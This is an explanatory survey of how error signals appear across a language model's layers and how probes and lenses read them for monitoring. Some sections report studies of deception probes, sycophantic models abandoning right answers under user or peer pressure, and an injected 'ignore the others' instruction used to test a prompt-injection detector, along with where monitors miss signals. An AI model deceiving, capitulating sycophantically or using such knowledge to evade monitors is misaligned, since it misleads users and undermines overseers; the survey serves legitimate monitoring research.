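# Where error signals appear across a network's layers, and whether monitors should read all of them

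## How information moves through the layers, and what a monitor can read

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes each piece of its output through a fixed series of steps called layers, which pass long lists of numbers called hidden states from one to the next. Anyone with access to the model's internals can record these numbers, and researchers can often use them to detect a wrong output before anyone has checked it against the world. An error signal is any pattern in the hidden states that predicts an output is wrong, unsupported, uncertain or knowingly false. A monitor runs alongside the model and uses such a pattern to flag outputs for attention. Its designers have to decide which layer to read, and whether reading many layers makes the monitor more dependable or only fits it better to its training data. Both decisions depend on what a layer does and what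 it means to read something from one.

### From tokens to a prediction

The model first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table of embeddings. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that appears often in this literature, each vector has 4,096 entries.

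Almost all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it. If h(l) is the state of one token after l layers, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l)),

where f stands for whatever the layer computes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it and adds a result back, and what a layer has written stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The state at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything written so far, so a signal that enters at layer 10 may well be readable at layer 25, though nothing guarantees it.

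Each layer writes to the stream twice, first through attention. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel to move information between tokens. For a given token, a head computes a weight for that token and for every earlier one, with the weights summing to one. It then adds a weighted mixture of material from those positions to the token's stream. Later tokens contribute nothing, since the model must predict them. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the state for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Strictly, then, f depends on the states of earlier tokens as well as on h(l).

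The second write comes from a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the block multiplies the state by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (replacing negative numbers with zero, for instance), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. Without the nonlinear step, the block could compute only weighted sums.

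After the last layer, the model rescales the final token's state and multiplies it by the output matrix. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Researchers can also apply the output matrix to the state at an earlier layer, which is the idea behind the logit lens. Because models differ in their number of layers, comparisons between them use the depth fraction, which is a layer's number divided by the total. Layer 16 of 32, for example, has a depth fraction of 0.5.

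### Probes and their scores

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state h(l) and predicts a label. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared them to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. For a yes-or-no label, a linear probe computes p = σ(w·h(l) + b). The weights w define one direction in the space of hidden states, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability.

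To train a probe, researchers collect labeled texts, run them through the model with its weights frozen, and save the state at a chosen layer and token. They then adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, and test the probe on examples held back from training. They fit a separate w and b for each layer.

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, used this method on three models of seven to eight billion parameters. Each of four benchmarks supplied up to 400 items, about half with a true answer and half with a false one. The probes read the last token of the answer, and the data were split 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose wrong options imitate plausible human errors, the best linear probe scored 0.914 for Llama at block 13 of 32 (a depth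 fraction of 0.41) and 0.915 for Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, at block 19 of 28 (0.68). The exact peaks call for some caution, because picking the best of some thirty blocks by their scores on about 80 test items inflates the winning block's score. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) follows a stricter procedure, fixing the layer and token first and using the test set only once.

The scores just quoted are AUROC values. A probe outputs a number, and the user chooses a threshold above which to raise a flag. Each threshold gives a hit rate (the share of errors flagged) and a false-alarm rate (the share of non-errors flagged). Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and AUROC is the area under it. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018) gives a more intuitive interpretation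 of AUROC as the probability that a random error scores above a random non-error. A probe that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.0.

A related quantity is the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, which is the gap between the mean scores of errors and non-errors divided by the spread (standard deviation) within each class. Suppose both classes have Gaussian scores with the same spread s. Draw one error and one non-error and subtract. The difference is again Gaussian, with its mean at the gap and a spread of s√2, and the error wins whenever the difference is positive. Hence

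AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An SNR of 1 gives 0.76, an SNR of 2 gives 0.92 and an SNR of 3 gives 0.98.

Real scores are not exactly Gaussian, but the formula still predicts AUROC well. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) projected hidden states onto the line between the average true example and the average false one, for nine combinations of model and dataset. The SNR along that line, which they report as Cohen's d, ran from 1.2 to 1.6. For those values the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.87, which matches the range they measured, even though statistical tests rejected normality in every case.

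A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, a monitor with an SNR of 2 and a threshold that flags 1% of non-errors catches only 37% of errors. If 1% of outputs are wrong, nearly three in four of its flags are false. AUROC does not reflect this high share of false flags, because it does not depend on how rare errors are.

### Four things called an error signal

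Papers on error detection use similar words for four different situations, which can be illustrated with the false sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The model may only be reading the sentence, which a user typed. It may have produced the sentence by mistake when answering a question. It may not have produced the sentence yet, but be in a state that makes a mistake likely. Or it may have produced the sentence under an instruction to deceive, with the right answer readable in its hidden states. The labels differ between these situations, and the layer and token at which a probe succeeds can differ too.

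The benchmark supplied every answer, so Aiersilan's probes concern the first case, the falsity of a statement the model reads. Detectors that sample several answers from the model and measure how much they disagree failed in the same experiment, never exceeding 0.541, because variation among the model's own answers has little to do with whether somebody else's answer is true.

Sampling works far better for detecting when the model's own answer is wrong. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model had answered trivia questions correctly. For an instruction-tuned Qwen model, classifiers using features built from the meanings of its main answer and twenty sampled answers scored 0.871. Adding token probabilities raised this to 0.884, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.908. For the corresponding Llama model, the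 gains were smaller, from 0.882 to 0.894 to 0.899. Hidden states helped, but the models' outputs already contained most of what the classifiers could learn about the models' mistakes.

The third kind of signal appears before the model answers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded hidden states after the model had read a question but before it generated any tokens, then trained linear probes to predict whether the answer would be correct. In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, probes trained on trivia also worked on other knowledge questions but did poorly on mathematical reasoning. Probe accuracy stopped improving in the intermediate layers. The probe score also correlated with whether a model would reply "I don't know", which suggests that the direction the probe learned reflects confidence as well as eventual correctness.

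The content of a knowingly false statement may not reveal that it is deceptive. The training data in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) include pairs in which the model's words are identical and only the instruction changes, from pretending to be an honest person to pretending to be a deceptive one. The paper concludes that probes trained on this data detect intent rather than content. For detecting deception, the position of the token a probe reads matters as much as the layer. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes for uninstructed deception were 91 to 93% accurate on the response tokens at layers 20 to 40, but only 54 to 58% accurate on the last token of the prompt at the same layers.

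These signals can also conflict within a single forward pass. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model may encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes related work on models fine-tuned to answer untruthfully in certain contexts, where probes at middle layers usually decoded the correct answer but probes at later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. A probe with high AUROC at depth 0.5 may therefore measure something different from one at depth 0.9, even if both are described as measuring truth.

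### Present, decodable, used

The statement "Layer 12 contains the information that the answer is wrong" can mean that the information is present in the layer's state, that a specified kind of decoder can extract it, or that the model uses it to compute its output. Each of these claims needs quite different evidence.

To say that a network's hidden state contains some piece of information is a very weak claim. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for almost all settings of a transformer's weights, two different prompts never give the same final state at the last token. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. The proof requires smooth components, so it does not cover models with compressed (quantized) weights, such as Aiersilan's. Where it applies, the state identifies the whole prompt, and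 with it every fact that the prompt determines, including whether a sentence in it is true. The theorem also holds for randomly initialised networks, so even a network that has learned nothing about Australia "contains", in this sense, the fact that the sentence about Sydney is false. Extracting that fact is a separate problem. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same point about the text itself, which the hidden states determine uniquely but which is hard to compute efficiently.

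Later layers cannot add information about the input, because a transformer computes the full set of token states at layer l+1 only from the full set at layer l. This limit follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Here X is the input, Y is the full set of token states at layer l, and Z is the full set at layer l+1.

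Yet probes often do better on deeper layers. Alain and Bengio found that in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of linear probes on held-out images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. They saw no contradiction, because a network is meant to put information into a convenient form.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the idea exact. Fix a family V of allowed predictors, for instance all linear probes. Let H_V(Y|X) be the smallest average penalty that any member of V can achieve when it predicts Y from X, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. Let H_V(Y|∅) be the smallest penalty without access to X. The usable information is the improvement:

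I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V, the set of functions available to the reader, contains every possible function. If V is limited, processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which holds all the information of the plain text, although a reader who cannot break the cipher can use almost none of it until somebody decrypts it. They describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality, which is true of usable information but can mislead. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more carefully that a computed feature creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

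The smallest example is exclusive-or. Suppose a state holds two bits, a and b, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label c is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The state determines c, so it contains one full bit of information about the label. A linear probe scores the state as w₁a + w₂b, which gives the two positive cases scores of w₁ and w₂ and the two negative cases scores of 0 and w₁ + w₂. Whatever the weights, the positive case scores higher in exactly two of the four positive-negative pairs, counting a tie as half. Every linear probe therefore has an AUROC of 0.5, and the usable information is zero.

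A feed-forward block can then compute max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a), which equals c, and write the result into an empty third slot of the stream. A probe that reads this slot recovers c perfectly, although the state still holds only the same one bit of information about c.

The inequality applies to all the token states taken together. A single token's state can still gain information, because attention brings it in from other tokens. Suppose that a belongs to the first token and b to the second. The second token's state begins with no information about c, since b alone does not make either value of c more likely. An attention head then copies a into the second token's state, and a feed-forward block computes c from a and b.

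| Stage | Second token's state | Information about c in that state | Best linear AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, b, 0) | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| After attention copies a | (a, b, 0) | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| After the feed-forward block writes c | (a, b, c) | 1 bit | 1.0 |

Most monitors read one token, often the last. When a probe's AUROC at that token rises between two layers, attention may have brought in new information from other tokens, or a feed-forward block may have transformed information already there. The increase alone doesn't show which happened.

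Calling a signal "decodable" also means little without saying what kind of probe reads it. In Aiersilan's experiments, a small neural network never beat a linear probe by more than 0.01. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* found a wider gap when predicting the success of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at its high reasoning setting. A linear probe scored 0.64 and a nonlinear one scored 0.76, so testing only the linear probe would have made the signal seem much weaker than it was.

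A probe's score cannot show whether the model uses the information, because that is a causal question. In the toy example, if every later layer and the output matrix gave the third slot a weight of zero, the probe for c would remain perfect, but erasing c would not change any output. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, warn that probes can rely on features unrelated to the model's performance, so they test theirs by altering the hidden state and measuring the effect on the output. Liang and colleagues found a milder case in a real model. They split the last token's state into directions that the output matrix expresses strongly and those it expresses weakly. A probe restricted to the weakly expressed part still predicted correctness well, but adding that part to the strongly expressed one barely improved the prediction.

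## What the logit lens and tuned lens show about intermediate predictions

Training a probe requires labeled examples of right and wrong outputs. A lens doesn't need labels because it converts a hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, the same kind of output the model already produces. Applying a lens at each layer gives a series of intermediate predictions. When the final answer is wrong, researchers can search the series for the layer where the wrong token became the top prediction. Their findings depend heavily on how the lens accounts for the remaining layers.

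### The logit lens

Belrose and colleagues credit the logit lens to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who found in 2020 that GPT-2's intermediate predictions converge fairly steadily on its final one. Write W_U for the model's output matrix and norm for the rescaling that comes before it. Then

LogitLens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · norm(h(l))).

The logit lens takes h(l), the state after layer l, and applies the same last steps that the model applies to its final state. The final state equals h(l) plus everything that later layers add, so using the lens is equivalent to setting those additions to zero.

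This works only if the middle layers store information in the format that the output matrix uses. The additive stream makes a shared format convenient, but nothing enforces one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that a layer can store a concept along whatever direction is useful for the next computation, and that only the last layers have to line up with the output matrix.

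Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, "Canberra" and "Sydney", and the output matrix takes the first entry of the state as Canberra's score and the second as Sydney's. Suppose also that the middle layers keep these scores in the opposite order and a late layer swaps them. A middle state of (0, 3) then favors Canberra, but the logit lens, ignoring the rescaling, gives Sydney a probability of e³/(1 + e³), or about 0.95. A monitor that relied on the lens would wrongly flag a confident mistake.

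The logit lens has similar problems on real models. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from it before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read. The lens also systematically favors some tokens. When they averaged its probabilities over many texts, the averages for GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits. A jump in the lens's output from one layer to the next may therefore reflect a change in how the model represents its prediction rather than a change in the prediction itself.

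### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to train a translator for each layer, consisting of a matrix A and a constant vector b:

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l)·h(l) + b(l)).

The vector b approximates what the later layers add on average, and the matrix A converts the state into the final layer's format. In the two-token example, A would swap the entries.

Training leaves the model frozen and runs ordinary text through it. If p is the model's final distribution and q is the lens's distribution at layer l, the translator minimizes the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

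KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)),

where the sum runs over all vocabulary tokens v. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. Because the target is the model's own prediction, a translator gains nothing from learning facts that the model's output does not reflect. A probe trained on truth labels has no such restraint.

The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. Perplexity measures how poorly a predictor does on real text, and a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to guessing evenly among ten tokens. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, found the same advantage in Mamba and RWKV, which process text recurrently instead of with standard attention. Perplexity again fell steadily with depth. A tuned lens can also work on a fine-tuned version of its model. Translators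 trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, its chat-tuned descendant, as translators trained on Vicuna itself.

Belrose and colleagues ran two causal tests of whether the lens and the model rely on the same features, which low perplexity does not prove. In the first, they found the directions whose erasure most changed the lens's output. They then erased each one from the model's hidden state by fixing it at its average value, and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. In the second test, they replaced the values of the ten most influential directions with values from another text and checked whether the two outputs shifted the same way. The shifts agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens,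 and better in later layers than in early ones, so the early part of a trajectory is the least trustworthy.

### An early monitor that read every layer

Belrose and colleagues then used whole trajectories to look for prompt injections, which are instructions slipped into a prompt to hijack the model. They ran Pythia-12B on nine question-answering and classification tasks, with and without an added instruction to ignore the others and print a particular wrong answer. At each layer, they recorded the log probability the tuned lens gave each answer option, and they joined these numbers into one list per prompt. A standard outlier detector, fitted only to normal prompts, scored how unusual each new list was.

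A second detector, fitted for comparison, used the full hidden state at a single middle layer. It measured how far a state lay from normal states, relative to their spread.

| Task | AUROC, tuned lens at all layers | AUROC, full state at one middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, MNLI, QNLI, QQP, SST-2 | 1.00 on each | 1.00 on each |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 |
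| MC TACO | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The detector that read every layer did better than the single-layer detector on one task and worse on two. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of layers, because the first detector used a few answer probabilities per layer and the second used thousands of numbers from one layer. Belrose and colleagues suspected that combining the two would work better than either alone.

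The labels here mark tampered prompts, so this is a different task from detecting wrong answers. Every tampered prompt contained the same sentence, with only the named answer changed, and no normal prompt contained it. The perfect scores may therefore show that Pythia processes an unfamiliar instruction differently, whether or not it is hostile.

### Right answers that later layers overturn

The most cited lens result about errors comes from *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023). Halawi and colleagues showed 11 models a few labeled examples before each new item, using 14 text-classification datasets. In one condition, they mislabeled all the examples by a consistent rule. In a sentiment task, for instance, they labeled every positive sentence "negative" and every negative one "positive". They then used the logit lens to read each layer's classification of the new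 item and scored it against the true label.

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were right or wrong. It then diverged sharply between the two cases, and with wrong examples it declined from there to the output. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the split came between layers 13 and 14, about halfway through the network, on all but two datasets. It came at layers 13 to 17 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and at layer 9 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B.

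Halawi and colleagues also compared each full model with a version whose late layers wrote nothing, which is the same thing as reading the logit lens at the cut. These are average accuracies in percent, with standard errors of about 1.5:

| Model, last layer kept | Wrong examples, full model | Wrong examples, late layers off | Right examples, full model | Right examples, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
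| GPT-J, 16 | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL, 30 | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX, 32 | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

The gain is large for GPT-J, but for GPT-NeoX it is smaller than the standard error. Even in GPT-J, accuracy at layer 16 was already 16 points lower with wrong examples than with right ones. Most of the later drop came from attention. Switching off only the late attention heads raised GPT-J's accuracy to 47.6%, while switching off only the late feed-forward blocks left it at 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to heads that copy labels from earlier examples. Removing five of these heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples.

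It is debatable whether these outputs are errors. A model that sees forty sentences labeled by a reversed rule and then continues the rule has predicted the text well. The experiment shows that the true label can be easier to read from the middle layers than from the final ones when the context favors a different label, but not that ordinary mistakes arise this way.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens fails, and found the same rise and fall. More recent studies have used newer models and a different source of error, a user who states a wrong opinion. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions and added a sentence in which the user endorsed a wrong option. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens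 showed no strong preference in the first ten layers. The runs with and without an opinion diverged between layers 16 and 19 of 32, and the user's option moved ahead at about layer 19. The correct option never had a strong lead before that. This suggests that the opinion prevented the right answer from forming, whereas in Halawi and colleagues' experiment the later layers overturned a right answer that had already formed.

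A lens can also miss the moment when an error begins. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the same model with similar questions in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. Their logit lens, restricted to the four answer letters, stayed near chance (0.25 each) through layer 16. They then took the last token's state from a run without the opinion and inserted it at the same layer of a run with the opinion. This began to restore the original answer at about layer 12. In a control that swapped the answer letters and contained no opinion, the same operation had almost no effect before layer 17. So for about four layers, the last token's state carried an influence that would change the answer but that the lens could not decode.

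### Known facts, wrong answers

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, looked for naturally occurring errors. They wrote more than 30,000 prompts asking for facts in several wordings and kept the facts that Llama-2-7B-chat got right in one wording and wrong in another. For example, the model correctly answered "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but when a question asked for Barrow's professional field, it replied that the field was not clear. Because the model could answer the first prompt, a lack of knowledge does not explain its failure on the second.

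Jiang and colleagues tracked the first token of the right answer through the 32 layers in both cases. In successful runs, it reached the top rank before the output layer 78% of the time. In failed runs, it did so 31% of the time and reached the top five 57% of the time. So in most failed runs, the model did not retrieve the fact. In a minority, the right token rose in rank and later layers suppressed it, much as in Halawi and colleagues' experiment.

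The probability of the token the model produced also changed differently across layers for correct and wrong tokens. Under the tuned lens, a correct token's probability stayed near zero and then climbed steeply at around layer 20 (a depth fraction of 0.63). A wrong token tended to have some probability from the first layers and showed no such jump. Under the logit lens, the wrong token appeared only in the last two layers. The same error thus seems to start in the early or late layers, depending on the lens. This may be because the tuned lens's constant vector favors common tokens whatever the input, and evasive replies such as "not clear" begin with a common token.

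From these curves Jiang and colleagues built a detector. It takes the probability of the output token at every layer and feeds the whole curve to a linear classifier, so it does not need to know the right answer. Accuracy on a held-out fifth of the data was as follows:

| Input to the classifier | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-2-13B-chat | OPT-6.7B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-lens curve | 83.9% | 84.9% | 85.6% | 82.4% |
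| Tuned-lens curve | 85.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% | 76.4% |
| Both curves | 87.9% | 87.8% | 86.5% | 82.2% |

The detector works, but two gaps in the design limit what the experiment shows about depth. Jiang and colleagues shuffled all the curves before splitting them, so the same question templates, and probably the same facts, appear in both training and test data. A classifier could then learn which wordings tend to fail. They also did not train a classifier on the final layer's probability alone, so it is unclear how much the other layers contributed.

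### A lens built from the model's own later layers

A trained translator may exploit a correlation between what a state contains now and what later layers will bring in from other tokens, in which case the lens outputs a prediction that the model has not yet formed. Li and Janson (2024) raise this concern in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* and offer an alternative that reuses the model's own components.

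Their starting point is a way to switch off part of a network. Setting a component's output to zero can do more than delete information, because zero may be a value that the later layers never met in training. Li and Janson instead choose the constant that does least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of KL(original output ‖ output with the component fixed at a).

The Optimal Constant Attention (OCA) lens at layer l replaces the output of every later attention layer with a trained constant for the last token, and lets the feed-forward blocks run as usual. The last token receives no more information from other tokens, but the model can still process the information that token already holds. For GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and states of 1,600 entries, the lens has at most 76,800 trained parameters, compared with about 2.6 million in a single tuned-lens matrix.

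In GPT-2-XL, the OCA lens's divergence from the final prediction fell below 0.01 at around layer 35, a level that the tuned lens did not reach even at the last layer. The OCA lens also did better on both kinds of causal test at all layers. On Halawi and colleagues' datasets, it usually widened the lead of the best intermediate layer over the final output. On one of them, a topic-classification task, the lead grew from 19.2 points under the tuned lens to 28.8 with wrong examples in the prompt, and from 2.9 to 18.0 with right ones. Choosing the best layer after the fact inflates these leads, but an intermediate prediction can evidently beat the final one even when the prompt contains no misleading examples. A monitor therefore cannot treat a disagreement between the two predictions as a sign that the context has corrupted the answer.

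### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues' 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its question is how a small change in the present state would alter the final one. The table of all such sensitivities, one for each pair of entries, is a matrix of derivatives known as a Jacobian. Averaging it over many texts and positions gives one matrix per layer:

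J(l) = E[∂h(L)/∂h(l)], and JLens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(l)·h(l))).

The J-lens reduces to the logit lens when J(l) is the identity matrix. It would reproduce the later layers' computation exactly if those layers were linear with no constant terms. Because they are not linear, the true derivatives vary from prompt to prompt, and their average is an approximation. The derivatives also include effects on later tokens. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the logit and tuned lenses mainly estimate the next token, while the J-lens shows which words the current state is pushing the model toward. The survey also notes that the J-lens still works one token at a time and that in late layers it reduces to the model's output.

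In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used the J-lens on models that abandon a right answer under social pressure. A typical question asks which country contains a person's birthplace. The model answers correctly, three scripted peers give the same wrong country, and the model answers again. Nobody in the conversation names the city of birth. If a lens finds that city while the model is repeating its peers' answer, the model is still representing a step toward the right answer.

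Ni and Zou measured how often the unstated word linking question and answer, such as the city, was among the lens's top 100 tokens, then subtracted the rate for an unrelated control. For answers in which the model gave in, the difference with the J-lens was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B. With the logit lens, it was 0.06, 0.05 and 0.00 at the same layers. The J-lens difference was only 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B, but it rose to 0.25 when Ni and Zou hid the model's earlier answer from it.

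The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens depends partly on the cutoff. When Ni and Zou compared ranks directly, the logit lens also ranked the linking word above the control. The difference between the lenses disappeared in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly reversed in Gemma. Ni and Zou had also chosen the layers for Qwen3.6-27B and Llama using a rule that favored the J-lens on separate development data.

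Their failed control matters more for monitoring. In an earlier version of the study, a coordinator told the model which multiple-choice letter to report, regardless of its own answer. A readout at a layer chosen in advance ranked the model's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. When a model states a wrong answer, failing to find the right one inside it is therefore very weak evidence that the right one is gone, although finding it is informative. A working monitor would also need the name of the city to look for, and with that it could check the stated answer directly.

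### Can a lens say where to put a probe?

Dimofte, Bau and colleagues tried a more modest use of the J-lens in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (November 2026). Finding the best place for a probe normally means training one at every layer, and sometimes at every token. They asked whether a lens could find that place without labels. For a chosen topic, they listed related vocabulary tokens and defined loudness as the logarithm of the total probability that the J-lens gives to those tokens.

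They tested this on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B while the models reasoned through grid mazes. The topic was direction, represented by several hundred tokens such as "left" and its translations. The probes predicted which of four moves the model would make if forced to answer at that point in its reasoning, so chance accuracy was 0.25.

Loudness was an adequate guide to which layer to probe. In GPT-OSS-20B it peaked at layer 15, where a linear probe scored 0.800, while the best layer, 17, scored 0.818. Dimofte and colleagues acknowledge that taking a middle layer would have done about as well, because accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20. In Qwen the loudest layer, 27 of 40, was also the best or tied for best, although they had fitted the lens at only nine layers.

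Loudness was more useful for choosing tokens. At every layer of GPT-OSS-20B, probes scored 0.12 to 0.16 higher on loud tokens than on random ones, and in Qwen the difference reached 0.25. Even a probe trained only on random tokens did better on loud ones, 0.751 against 0.655, so the loud states themselves were easier to read. The relation held after Dimofte and colleagues removed all direction words and their neighbors, and also when probes predicted a label taken from the maze itself, namely whether the goal lay to the left or the right.

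These experiments did not study errors. The words for direction are easy to list, but it is not clear which words would stand for "this answer is wrong." Even within the mazes, the results for a second, broader topic, the layout of the grid, were inconclusive because probes could hardly decode it anywhere.

### What lenses miss

The depth at which a lens first shows something depends partly on the lens. The exclusive-or example from the previous section illustrates this. After attention copies a to the second token, that token's state is (a, b, 0), and the next feed-forward block will write c, which is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. We assume that the output matrix reads only the third slot, and we ignore the rescaling.

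| Lens | What stands in for the later layers | Recovers c from (a, b, 0)? |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | No, the third slot is empty |
| Tuned lens | A trained affine map | No, no linear score separates the cases |
| OCA lens | The real feed-forward blocks, with constant attention | Yes, because it runs the block that computes c |
| Jacobian lens | Average derivatives | No, the derivatives cancel |

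The derivatives in the last row cancel because, in the two cases where a and b differ, raising a raises c when a is larger and lowers c when a is smaller, so the average is zero. All four lenses receive the same state, but only one outputs the answer, one layer before the model writes it. A low prediction loss at layer l therefore shows that the lens can compute the answer from the state at that layer, but the model may not have computed it yet.

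A second limit is that every lens ends with the output matrix, so it expresses a state as a preference among tokens. A direction that has little effect on the matrix's output will hardly show up in a lens, even if it separates right answers from wrong ones well. Liang and colleagues' probes, described in the previous section, predicted correctness well from such directions. A general signal of doubt that favored no particular word would be equally hard to spot, at least until the model was about to write something like "I'm not sure".

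Dimofte and colleagues found a wide gap between the J-lens and a linear probe, even for a topic with plenty of words. At layer 15 of GPT-OSS-20B, on the loudest tokens, they used the J-lens as a classifier by taking whichever of the four moves it rated highest. It scored 0.266, barely above chance, while a linear probe trained on the same states scored 0.800.

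## What probes trained at each layer show about where errors become readable

A linear probe can find signals that a lens misses, but researchers must train a separate probe for each layer they want to compare. Many have done so, and their results differ on where errors become readable. Some find a signal after one layer, most find it in the middle of the network, and some find it only near the end. Much of the difference comes from the kind of error they measured, especially whether the false claim was already in the text or the model was still working out its answer.

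### The layer sweep

In the standard experiment, called a layer sweep, researchers train one probe per layer with the same labeled examples, token and settings. They then score every probe on the same held-out examples and plot AUROC against depth. Only the layer changes, so a rise in the curve means the signal has become easier for that kind of probe to read at that token.

The probe score at layer 0 is a useful check. Before any layer has acted, the last token's state depends only on which token it is, so if every prompt ends with the same token, the probe must score exactly 0.5. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) got this score in all five of their setups. A higher score would have meant that the last token alone predicted the label.

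Papers also number layers differently. Aiersilan counts the embedding as 0, so block 14 is the state after 14 blocks. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, count the first layer's output as 0, so their layer 16 is the seventeenth. A one-layer difference between two papers can therefore come from numbering alone.

### False statements already in the text

Aiersilan trained probes at each layer of three models, using four benchmarks that supply the answers to be judged. In every case, AUROC rose through the early blocks, leveled off, and dipped slightly near the output, with the highest scores at 40% to 90% of depth. On TruthfulQA, the linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B peaked at block 13 of 32 and a small neural-network probe peaked at block 14, both with a score of about 0.914. On HaluEval, where each question comes with a supporting passage and either a correct or an invented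 answer, the score stayed near 0.998 from about block 12 to block 24.

A much earlier signal also appears on HaluEval, in the first block. Aiersilan found that the last answer token spread its attention more widely over the text when the answer was invented. This spread alone gave an AUROC of 0.941 for Llama, 0.902 for Mistral and 0.866 for Qwen, but it did not work on benchmarks without a supporting passage. The signal probably reflects only matches between words in the answer and the same words in the passage, which a single block can detect.

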